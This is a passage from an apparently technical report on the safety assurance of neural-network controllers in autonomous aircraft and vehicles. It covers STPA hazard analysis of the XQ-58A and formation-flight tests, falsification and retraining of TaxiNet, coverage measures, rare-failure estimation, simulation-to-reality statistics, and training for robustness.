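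| Given too early, too late or out of order | The controller orders the waveoff after the aircraft has become too slow to climb away |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller ends the climb before the aircraft is clear of obstacles |

Finally, the team looks for causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. In the example, the controller has no direct measurement of crosswind at the landing site. While still at altitude, it estimates the crosswind from sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side. The sideslip is high, so the estimated crosswind is too strong and the controller immediately orders a waveoff, although fuel is low.

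The operator could still prevent the loss by forcing a landing, so the team analyses that command too. The operator knows fuel is low and has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, but the controller does not pass on its own crosswind estimate. The operator therefore expects the aircraft to land and sends no override. After the unexpected waveoff, the operator may request another landing, which the controller will abort for the same reason.

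This can happen without any component failing. The scenario also suggests several remedies: send the crosswind estimate to the operator, wait for a measurement at lower altitude before aborting, or give low fuel priority over crosswind. A component-by-component failure analysis could easily miss all of these remedies because it would find each component working.

### The XQ-58A: testing the safeguards around a black box

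In July 2023, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning flew the US Air Force's XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered uncrewed aircraft. Mobility Engineering's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie* reports that the same algorithms had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot, in December 2022. The presentation by Bowers (40th Flight Test Squadron) and Thomas (MIT) describes the STPA work that preceded the 2023 flight.

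The learned agent received the aircraft's state, the safety limits and information about other objects. It commanded the roll rate, the throttle and the load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity). The agent had trained in simulation, and it and the aircraft came from separate programmes.

The analysts did not try to explain the agent's decisions. They treated it as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it, which they called the Autonomy Safety Sandbox, could handle every situation that might result. There were three layers of safeguards:

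| Layer | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Envelope trips disable the agent if the aircraft exceeds speed or altitude limits. Command limiters clip each command to a permitted range. |
| Agent | Simulation training teaches the agent to stay within limits. Redundant envelope trips make the agent disable itself if it exceeds them. |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and does so if the aircraft exceeds an abort limit. Briefings prepare the team for possible unsafe behaviour. |

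The black-box assumption makes this a demanding test. Because the analysts assume the agent might do anything, they cannot count its training as a safeguard, and the other safeguards have to be sufficient on their own.

The work took 11 days over three sessions. The first lasted four days, combined training in STPA with analysis, and covered only the aircraft. The second took five days and added the agent. The third took two days and covered a more detailed version of the agent. The team's control structure included a test conductor, a remote pilot, an autonomy operator, the pilot of a chase aircraft, the flight computer and the agent. It also showed the software that levels the aircraft before returning control to the remote pilot.

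The first finding was that the command limiters could let unsafe manoeuvres through. They checked the size of each command separately, so they could not block an unsafe combination. For example, an airframe may withstand a hard pull or a fast roll, but not both together. The limiters also did not take earlier commands into account. Suppose the roll-rate limit is 30 degrees per second and the agent commands 10 to the right, 15 to the left, 20 to the right and 25 to the left. The limiter would permit every command even though the swings are growing. Clipping would eventually cap their size but would not stop the oscillation. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. It would have to consider commands together and over time.

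The team also had trouble testing the mechanism that automatically disabled the agent. Its altitude and airspeed limits were hard to change, so the only way to test it in flight was to approach the real limits. With adjustable limits, the team could have set a temporary minimum altitude far above the ground, let the aircraft descend through it and checked that the agent switched off. Bowers and Thomas called for adjustable limits and for testers to be involved earlier in system design.

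The third finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control when it was. A pilot could therefore wait for the agent to correct the flight path when the agent was not flying, much like the operator in the waveoff example. The recommendation was to indicate the agent's status unambiguously.

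None of these three findings required knowledge of the network's weights, and all concern conventional equipment that engineers can redesign. Bowers and Thomas judged the three-layer framework effective but imperfect. Extra test procedures could compensate for some weaknesses, but the procedures tended to be heavy-handed, and some problems received only makeshift repairs because the design was already fixed. They therefore recommended using STPA during design, with at least five days for a detailed analysis and with operators and system experts present.

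They also reported that STPA had identified new test hazards and gaps. They gave no count and no comparison with an ordinary safety review of the same flight, so it is unclear how much STPA added. The black-box approach also needs safeguards that do not rely on the learned component. An altitude trip can use its own altitude measurement, but a safeguard for the taxiing aircraft would repeat TaxiNet's errors if it took the aircraft's position from TaxiNet.

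### Formation flight: when the safeguard causes the hazard

A safeguard can also issue unsafe commands. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed a planned flight test, Have Leash, before anyone had built the system. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed lead aircraft. Run-time assurance software would check each command and, where necessary, replace it with the closest one that avoided a collision and kept the aircraft inside a geofence, a set boundary on the map. A separate monitor would return control to an onboard safety pilot if the aircraft left a restricted range of speeds, angles and loads.

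The researchers listed five losses and six hazards. The hazards were loss of separation, loss of control, departure from the permitted airspace, manoeuvres violent enough to harm the pilot or the aircraft, failure to keep the test data and failure to carry out the planned operations. They included lost data because a flight without usable data would have to be repeated, exposing the crew to risk again.

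The analysis produced five requirements for the network's command signal and 16 for the output of the run-time assurance software. The main requirement for the network was that its training should either penalise violations of safety limits or use run-time assurance. The others dealt with faults, timing and data recording. Because the network's commands had to pass through the run-time assurance software, more of the safety argument depended on that software, and the researchers had to consider more ways it could go wrong.

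Several of these scenarios involve no broken part. The run-time assurance software does not account for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so it could avoid a collision by steering the wingman into air that makes it lose control. The requirements assign this risk to the safety pilot. In another scenario, the software sends a speed in feet per second and the next component treats it as knots, so a command of 400 feet per second would become about 675 feet per second. In a third, an engineer switches the protection off and then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the lead. The control interface must check for this and warn the crew before the protection is switched back on.

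The exercise also changed the control structure by showing the need for six more signals, including status reports from the network, settings from the crew and data for the recorder. The team also decided that before a new geofence entered in flight reaches the run-time assurance software, the interface should check that the aircraft can still avoid crossing it. Such changes are easy to make on a diagram, whereas the XQ-58A team had to work around a finished design. Still, Hobbs and colleagues say the requirements are at an early research stage, and they analysed a restricted daytime test with two aircraft and a safety pilot, not an operational mission.

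### Analysing a policy with no separate functions

Black-box analysis can identify unsafe commands, but it doesn't show when the network is likely to issue them. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) was an Army-funded attempt to find out more. In a conventional drone, engineers can draw navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing as separate functions in the control structure. A single network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no such divisions, and analysing every combination of state and action is not feasible.

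The researchers trained a simulated delivery drone on the whole task, then divided the mission, rather than the network, into three phases and tested the drone on each: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They listed the unsafe control actions for each phase and used simulated flights to look for their causes. With a single tree in the way, the drone succeeded every time in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The main cause of the failures was a correction that was too weak or too strong.

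The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those in training, with obstacles of similar size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. The baseline consisted of 20 flights, and a drone that fails on one flight in ten would still complete 20 flights without a failure about one time in eight. During the baseline flights, the drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, a hazard by the researchers' own definition.

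*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation of the work, reports that adding wind to the training raised success from 55% to 95%, which suggests that hazard analysis can guide retraining. However, the presentation describes the 55% condition as heavy wind, while the later paper describes it as medium wind. The presentation also shows the baseline flights keeping the minimum separation. The improvement therefore needs to be confirmed with more flights under clearly stated conditions.

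### No proof of completeness and no probabilities

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command fits into one of them. A team can still miss unsafe commands because it has to think of the circumstances that make them unsafe, such as low fuel combined with a misleading crosswind estimate, and the number of possible circumstances has no limit. A missing feedback path in the diagram or an unlisted hazard can also leave gaps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing causal scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check whether they are complete. This can make omissions easier to see, but it does not prove that none remain.

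According to the handbook, STPA found every causal scenario in comparative studies that traditional methods found, plus many others, at much lower cost. The people who developed and teach STPA wrote the handbook, so a defence programme should treat this claim as promising, not as proof that one STPA study is enough. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, has sponsored a joint effort by several countries' authorities to learn STPA and evaluate its use in aviation safety.

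STPA also does not estimate how often a hazard will occur, unlike a risk matrix, which ranks each hazard by severity and likelihood. Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that nobody can predict likelihood accurately for a new system that differs from its predecessors, particularly in its software. Past accident rates describe older designs and uses. A made-up probability could lead a programme to ignore a serious hazard, whereas STPA keeps an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists.

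The people approving a test still have to decide which problems to fix first and how much risk to accept. They can rank STPA's results by the severity of the losses involved, but this does not distinguish a hazard that might arise on every flight from one that might arise once in 10,000 flights. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, required the run-time assurance software to act only when necessary, but left designers to set the acceptable rates of missed interventions and false alarms. Measuring the actual rates requires tests or simulations under stated conditions. Automated scenario search can try far more conditions than a group of experts can discuss, but it needs the hazard analysis to define what counts as a violation.

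## Searching for failure scenarios and measuring how much has been covered

Once a hazard analysis has supplied a requirement, such as keeping a taxiing aircraft close to the centreline, engineers can use software to search for conditions that break it. This automated search is called falsification. Unlike a verifier, a falsifier only has to find one run that breaks the requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that this makes falsification the easier problem and that it requires fewer assumptions about the system. Falsification therefore works even on a complete vehicle with cameras. However, a search that finds no failures generally cannot prove that none exist, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out.

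### How the score guides the search

A falsification tool repeats four steps:

1. Engineers describe the environment with parameters, such as the time of day, the cloud cover and the vehicle's starting position, and give each one a range.
2. The tool picks a value for each parameter and runs the whole system in a simulator under those conditions.
3. It scores the run by its distance from violating the requirement.
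4. It uses the scores so far to choose the next values.

The score, called robustness, is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it does not. For example, if the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline throughout a run, robustness is 1.5 minus the largest offset in metres. Three runs with largest offsets of 0.4, 1.3 and 4 metres would score 1.1, 0.2 and −2.5. The first two both pass, so a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish them. Their scores show that the second came much closer to failing, so the tool should try conditions similar to that run's next.

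Cross-entropy sampling is one simple way to use the scores. The tool runs a batch of random tests, keeps those with the lowest scores, shifts its sampling probabilities towards their parameter values and repeats the process. After several rounds, most tests use conditions in which the system performs worst. Other tools use general optimisation methods or train a second learning system to provoke failures.

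### The VerifAI study of TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues applied the VerifAI toolkit to TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had trained on, so they did not know where the gaps in its training data were. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this copy, which behaved much like Boeing's.

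The search space had six parameters: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its offset from the centreline, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Because many runs began outside that limit, the tests used a relaxed version, in which the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

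In more than 4,000 randomly chosen simulated runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway 9.1% of the time. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. These percentages don't estimate how often TaxiNet would succeed or fail at an airport, where an aircraft would rarely start 8 metres off the line and pointing the wrong way.

To find the causes, the researchers plotted the robustness score against each parameter. Performance was good in the late morning and consistently poor in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also dropped sharply when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, with scores near −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed a second runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and the simulated images confirmed that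 the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the network did worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true. Brightness could not be the cause, because the network did very well at noon. By comparing images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and that clouds made it much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they simulated a clear sky at different times of day, with and without shadows. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon when shadows were on, and the fluctuations disappeared when they were off.

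To locate the fault, the researchers then reran the failing cases with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the steering controller was sound and the network had caused all the failures.

### Retraining with the results

The researchers retrained TaxiNet on new images, keeping the training set the same size. The first version drew conditions at random from the scenario description, and the second used a sampling method that spreads them more evenly. The third drew half its images from the stretch around the intersection and 35% from the start of the runway, another weak spot. Each of these stretches had previously supplied a fifth of the images.

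| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, emphasising the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud but was less effective at the intersection. Even the targeted version usually strayed by several metres there, though it rarely left the runway. It also did worse than the other two retrained versions along the rest of the runway.

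Another experiment shows that a repair can make a network worse. The researchers took the version trained on random conditions and continued training it with 20% more images. The success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images came from the same random conditions, but fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection. A team that adds a known failure to the training data has to repeat the whole search, because the new network may fail somewhere else.

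Fremont and colleagues regard a 14% failure rate as clearly too high for a safety-critical system and stress that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The same scenario description generated both the training images and the test runs, so the improvement was shown only for conditions that the description covers. The study's more lasting result is its method of diagnosis, which traced thousands of failed runs to a few causes that engineers could check.

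### Measuring coverage over scenarios

Tests can find failures without showing how much of the operational design domain they have examined. Structural coverage cannot show this for a neural network, and *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites studies that found little or no correlation between neuron coverage and test adequacy. Cofer has suggested moving from "pixel space" to "scenario space", so that engineers judge a dataset by the situations it contains instead of by its images.

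The most direct way to measure coverage is to divide each parameter into levels and count the combinations tested. Ten levels for each of TaxiNet's six parameters give a million combinations, and a single simulator running 30-second tests in real time would need almost a year to complete them. Cofer considers such dense coverage feasible for some low-complexity systems, but most vehicles have too many parameters for it.

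Combinatorial coverage reduces the task by considering a few parameters at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* parameter values that appear in a set. Valid combinations exclude impossible ones, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. The measure suits failures that depend on a few conditions occurring together.

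Take a simplified taxiing test with three levels of light (morning, noon, afternoon), two of sky (clear, overcast) and two of position (ordinary runway, intersection). There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 full combinations. The number of pairs is 3 × 2 for light and sky, 3 × 2 for light and position, and 2 × 2 for sky and position, or 16 altogether. Each run covers three pairs, and these six runs cover all 16:

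| Run | Light | Sky | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning | Clear | Ordinary |
| 2 | Morning | Overcast | Intersection |
| 3 | Noon | Clear | Intersection |
| 4 | Noon | Overcast | Ordinary |
| 5 | Afternoon | Clear | Ordinary |
| 6 | Afternoon | Overcast | Intersection |

The six runs cover every pair of values but only 6 of the 12 three-way combinations, or 50%. The shadow problem needs an afternoon and a clear sky, so run 5 would include it. All six runs would miss a failure that occurred only at an intersection on a clear afternoon. Covering pairs instead of full combinations saves more runs as the problem grows. Six parameters with five levels each have 15,625 full combinations, but 25 well-chosen runs can cover every pair.

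A programme that reports such a percentage should also report how it chose the levels, because that choice affects what the figure means. If one level of position spans 1,200 to 1,600 metres, a single run starting at 1,250 metres counts as covering it, even though TaxiNet's worst failures began about 100 metres further on. The choice of parameters matters even more, because a programme can fully cover light, sky and position without testing for standing water.

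The same counting can compare two datasets. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* also describes set-difference combinatorial coverage, which identifies combinations that appear in one dataset but not in the other. A defence programme could use it to list the conditions that occurred in an exercise but not in the training data.

For continuous parameters, engineers can measure distances instead of counting combinations. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) places a regular grid over the parameter ranges and measures how far each grid point is from the nearest test. The coverage score approaches 1 as the tests get closer to the grid points. On a test problem with a known answer, 999 evenly spaced tests scored 0.77, but their estimate of the failure probability was off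 by 58%. A search that concentrated on likely failures scored only 0.64, but its estimate was off by less than 1%. A high score can mean that most tests were run where failure was unlikely, so measuring coverage complements a targeted search but cannot replace it.

Coverage can also mean how much of the true range of failures a test-scenario generator reproduces, which is how *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures it. This helps researchers compare generators on problems whose failures they already know. A team testing a new vehicle can't calculate this measure because it doesn't know the true range of failures.

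### Estimating rare failures

Random testing becomes inefficient as a system improves. Suppose an aircraft fails in half of the taxi runs with strong glare and in no others, and that one run in 1,000 has strong glare. The probability of failure is then 0.0005 per run, so finding one failure would take 2,000 random runs on average.

Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then corrects for this. If glare occurs in half of the 1,000 simulated runs, about 250 of them will fail. Glare is 500 times as common in these runs as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 250 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005, the correct value. In general, a test condition *x* has the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is its probability in real operations and *q* its probability in the test.

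Moss and colleagues used this idea on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach. They varied the glide angle and the distance to the runway in the flight simulator X-Plane, and fitted a statistical model to predict where the network would miss the runway. They used the model to choose further tests where its predictions were uncertain, near the boundary between success and failure, and where failure was likely. The network failed 571 of 999 tests, whereas ordinary sampling would have produced about six failures. After weighting the results, they estimated the probability of failure at 0.0058. The company Xwing, which funded the work, was using the method to supplement the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

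The estimate depends heavily on *p*, the assumed frequency of each condition. If glare in the earlier example actually occurs in one run in 100, the same 250 failures imply a probability ten times higher. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend learning the frequencies from flight data. A civil cargo route can supply such data, but the frequencies are much harder to justify for a military vehicle that may go somewhere new, against an opponent who chooses the conditions.

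Targeted tests may also miss an entire region of failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore mixes them with tests drawn from the ordinary distribution. If a fifth of the tests come from that distribution, *q* is never less than a fifth of *p*, so no weight can exceed 5 and no single unexpected failure can dominate the result. Recent work has also tried to avoid needing an explicit formula for *p*. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) steers a generative model with approximate robustness scores and shows that this amounts to importance sampling under certain assumptions.

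### Adaptive stress testing and a commercial truck

Adaptive stress testing aims instead to find the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. A learning algorithm controls disturbances such as wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles, and chooses them step by step. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. The penalty matters because some failures are always possible. As Lee and colleagues note, an oncoming car can swerve into another driver's lane at the last moment and cause an unavoidable collision. They used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report that the method found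 more failures, and more likely ones, than their baseline methods did.

Most earlier tests of these search methods on road vehicles used simple academic driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the planning software of a commercial autonomous truck, adding errors to the perceived position of a car cutting in ahead. The planner follows a hierarchy of rules and then optimises its path, so the study provides more evidence about the search methods than about learned components.

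In 2,000 randomly sampled runs, the truck never hit the car. A trained stress-testing agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous error sequences, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These rates measure how efficiently each method finds crashes, not how often the truck would crash. The generative model's collisions were more varied and involved much more probable sensor errors, while the stress-testing agent tended to repeat one pattern. Five of the generative model's nine collisions were planner failures, and in the other four braking could no longer have prevented the crash.

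The agent caused collisions in 96% of the training runs with one learning rate, but in only 3% with a rate about three times higher. Someone who had tried only the higher rate might have concluded that the planner was very hard to break. A programme that offers an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety should therefore show that the same search can find failures in a system known to have them.

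### What the simulator leaves out

None of these methods can find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. For example, TaxiNet's shadow problem disappeared when the researchers switched off the shadows, so no number of runs in a simulator without shadows would have found it. The same study could not examine light rain, because X-Plane seemed to draw rain only above about a quarter of its maximum intensity.

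Physical tests can show how far simulated results carry over to the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared the two in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which Assured Autonomy partly funded. They built a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. In about 2% of 1,294 simulated runs, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe.

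The researchers chose seven cases and ran them a total of 23 times on the track with a real car and a moving dummy. Two of the cases had been unsafe in simulation. In eight track runs of these two, the car was unsafe five times and hit the dummy once. The other five cases had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were also safe. In the one unsafe run, the distance shrank to 1.94 metres, although the simulator had predicted 5.85 metres.

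Simulation was thus good at picking tests worth running. Random testing on the track would have found the same failures slowly, since eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. Simulation was much worse at predicting what the car would do. In one case the smallest distance varied between 3 and 14 metres over five track runs. When the researchers fed recorded track conditions back into the simulator, the simulated and real paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds on a worst-case measure. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

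### What a series of trials without failure can prove

If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of luck would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this bound is close to 3/*n*. After 10,000 trials without failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0003 per trial. After 100 trials the bound is about 0.03. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*. For the truck's 2,000 collision-free runs it is 0.0015, or about one collision in 670 runs, so those runs are consistent with the collisions that the guided searches found.

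The formula holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system stays the same throughout. Running 100 trials on the same sunny afternoon provides much less evidence than running them on different days. Retraining can also make a system worse, as happened with TaxiNet when the extra intersection images made the network worse overall. After retraining, the count should start again from zero unless the team can justify carrying over earlier results.

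Neema's 2017 briefing included an illustrative target for reducing physical trials. It started from 10,000 to 100,000 trials and cut them to a tenth, a hundredth and finally a thousandth over the three phases. Applying the formula shows what those trials could establish on their own:

| | Physical trials | 95% upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000–100,000 | 0.0003–0.00003 |
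| Phase 1 | 1,000–10,000 | 0.003–0.0003 |
| Phase 2 | 100–1,000 | 0.03–0.003 |
| Phase 3 | 10–100 | 0.26–0.03 |

A vehicle that fails one time in four could still complete ten trials without failure. Models and simulation must therefore make up a factor of about 1,000 to give the confidence that the original number of trials would have given.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how much simulation can contribute to a simpler task, estimating average performance. They run some scenarios both in reality and in simulation, use these pairs to correct the simulator's bias, then add many runs that exist only in simulation. With *n* pairs and *k* extra simulations, the variance of the estimate is the usual variance from *n* real trials multiplied by

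1 − ρ² *k*/(*k* + *n*),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. For a self-driving car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 pairs gave as precise an average as 807 real trials alone. For a four-legged robot with a learned walking controller the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation saved practically nothing. After the researchers trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one, 145 pairs could do the work of 200 real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports savings of just over 20–25% with a related method for learned robot manipulation.

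Even unlimited simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.9 gives about a fivefold reduction, while a thousandfold reduction would need a correlation of about 0.9995. These figures apply to estimating an average. Luo and colleagues say their method may miss the rare, severe cases that matter for safety.

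The probability that a vehicle fails is at most the probability that the simulation fails plus the probability that the vehicle fails when the simulation is safe. Simulated runs are cheap, so a programme can do enough of them to put a very small upper bound on the first probability. The second is harder to bound when failures are rare, because it depends on what the simulator leaves out, and measuring it requires physical trials paired with simulated ones. A hundred pairs without a discrepancy still leave an upper bound of about 3%, the same as 100 physical trials without a failure would give with no simulator. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, one unsafe run out of 15 gives an upper bound of about 28%, even if the runs are treated as independent and representative.

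Counting successful trials therefore cannot achieve the thousandfold reduction, however many simulations accompany them. The additional confidence has to come from knowledge of how the vehicle works. For example, if a proof shows that the controller tolerates perception errors of up to 2 metres, physical tests can concentrate on measuring those errors, and a taxi run that never comes near the pavement edge still provides useful data. Moss and colleagues suggest using flight tests in a similar way, by flying some of the simulated cases that are safe to fly and comparing the network's outputs. These arguments all depend on assumptions about light, surfaces and sensors that may not hold where the vehicle is sent. DARPA has published no figures on how many physical trials the programme's methods saved.

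## Making learned behaviour hold when the environment changes

Every proof and test described so far applies to stated conditions, such as a range of light or a limit on perception error. A military vehicle may have to work outside those conditions. Engineers can prepare for this by training on more varied conditions or by letting the vehicle adjust itself as it operates. Researchers have measured improvements from both, mostly in small trials, but neither protects against every kind of change.

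### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Examples | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Light, weather, vegetation, worn markings | The right action is the same, but the network no longer recognises the scene |
| Vehicle dynamics | Wind, mud, a heavier payload, a damaged track | The same command moves the vehicle differently |
| Behaviour of others | A driver who cuts in, a ship that changes speed | The vehicle mispredicts what others will do |
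| Deception by an adversary | Objects or signals meant to mislead | Someone looks for conditions in which the network fails, then creates them |

TaxiNet's dependence on the time of day was a problem of appearance. One event can also cause several kinds of change at once. Snow, for example, hides the markings and reduces grip.

Changes in the behaviour of others are hard to prepare for because people react to the vehicle. If a robotic truck always gives way, other drivers may learn to push in front of it, and recordings made before deployment cannot include that reaction. DARPA acknowledges that it is often impossible to model exactly how an adversary acts in the real world. None of the four DARPA programmes discussed below appears to have published figures that isolate this kind of change.

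### Generalisation, stability and robustness

A draft aviation standard for machine learning, AS6983, asks developers to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. Cofer lists three properties that they have to examine:

- Generalisation concerns inputs that lie inside the operational design domain but between the training examples.
- Stability concerns small disturbances to an input, which should not cause large changes in the output.
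- Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain.

Suppose engineers trained the taxiing aircraft's network on photographs taken at 9 am and 11 am, and the design domain ends at sunset. A test at 10 am checks generalisation, adding slight sensor noise to a 9 am photograph checks stability, and a test just before sunset checks robustness. Good results on one property are weak evidence of good results on the others. For example, a network that always reports an offset of zero is perfectly stable but useless.

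"Robustness" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, and it is unrelated to the robustness score in falsification. None of the three properties covers conditions outside the design domain. A vehicle going to unfamiliar country needs either a wider design domain, supported by evidence, or a way to adapt.

The standard is now called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE described a cautious first issue, which they hoped to publish in June 2026. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and requires developers to freeze them before use. It applies only up to the third-highest of aviation's five criticality levels, leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue and excludes information security. The first issue could therefore cover a neural network trained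 on varied camera images, but not a controller that keeps learning while the vehicle moves. It also offers no guidance on resisting deception.

### More varied training conditions

The simplest remedy is to collect training data in more kinds of light, weather and terrain. A simulator can add further variety through domain randomisation, which changes textures, lighting, friction and sensor noise from run to run so that the network cannot rely on any one combination. Developers hope the real world will then look like one more variation.

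Randomisation covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary and the simulator can reproduce. Collected data can also miss conditions. In slides on its project on approving machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, reports a notable lack of tools for checking whether data are complete and representative. It also describes the balance between representativeness and diversity as delicate. A dataset that matches real frequencies contains few rare conditions, and adding more of them makes it less representative.

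Variety can also force a compromise. Suppose a tracked vehicle is 1 metre to one side of its path and commands a single correction of *u* metres. It actually moves *gu* metres, where *g* is 1 on firm ground and 0.5 on loose gravel, so the remaining error is |1 − *gu*| metres.

A controller trained only on firm ground learns *u* = 1, which gives no error there and an error of 0.5 metres on gravel. If a simulator instead draws *g* evenly from 0.5 to 1 during training, and the controller cannot tell which ground it is on, the command with the lowest average error is about 1.26. The error on gravel falls to 0.37 metres, but the vehicle now overshoots by 0.26 metres on firm ground.

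A controller that can detect the type of ground avoids this compromise by commanding 1 metre on firm ground and 2 metres on gravel. Varied training is therefore most useful when the sensors can distinguish between the conditions.

### What worst-case training gives up

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the conditions in the training data, while worst-case training minimises the largest loss over a chosen set of conditions. In the table, *w* stands for the network's weights, *c* for a condition and *L* for the loss. The lower rows show both objectives applied to the vehicle above, which spends 90% of its time on firm ground and 10% on gravel and still cannot tell the two surfaces apart.

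| | Average training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Choose *w* to minimise the mean of *L*(*w*, *c*) when *c* follows the probabilities *p* | Choose *w* to minimise the maximum of *L*(*w*, *c*) over all *c* in the set *C* |
| Engineers must supply | How often each condition occurs | Which conditions to include |
| Best command | 1 m | 1.33 m |
| Error on firm ground | 0 m | 0.33 m |
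| Error on gravel | 0.5 m | 0.33 m |
| Average error | 0.05 m | 0.33 m |

Worst-case training reduces the largest error by a third but makes the average error more than six times as large. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the hazard. If the pavement edge is 0.4 metres from the path, only the worst-case controller stays on the pavement on both surfaces. If there is no edge nearby, worst-case training gains little and makes the vehicle less accurate for nine-tenths of its journey.

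For image networks, developers often approximate the maximum by searching for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, then training on the altered image. The search takes extra computing time and may miss the true maximum. Accuracy on unaltered images can also fall sharply, as it did for the VNN-COMP image classifiers trained for provability.

The protection also covers only the set *C*. A network trained against small changes in pixel values has no particular protection against mud on the lens or a shadow across the road. If the engineers add every condition they can imagine to *C*, the least favourable one determines how the network behaves in all of them, even if it almost never occurs.

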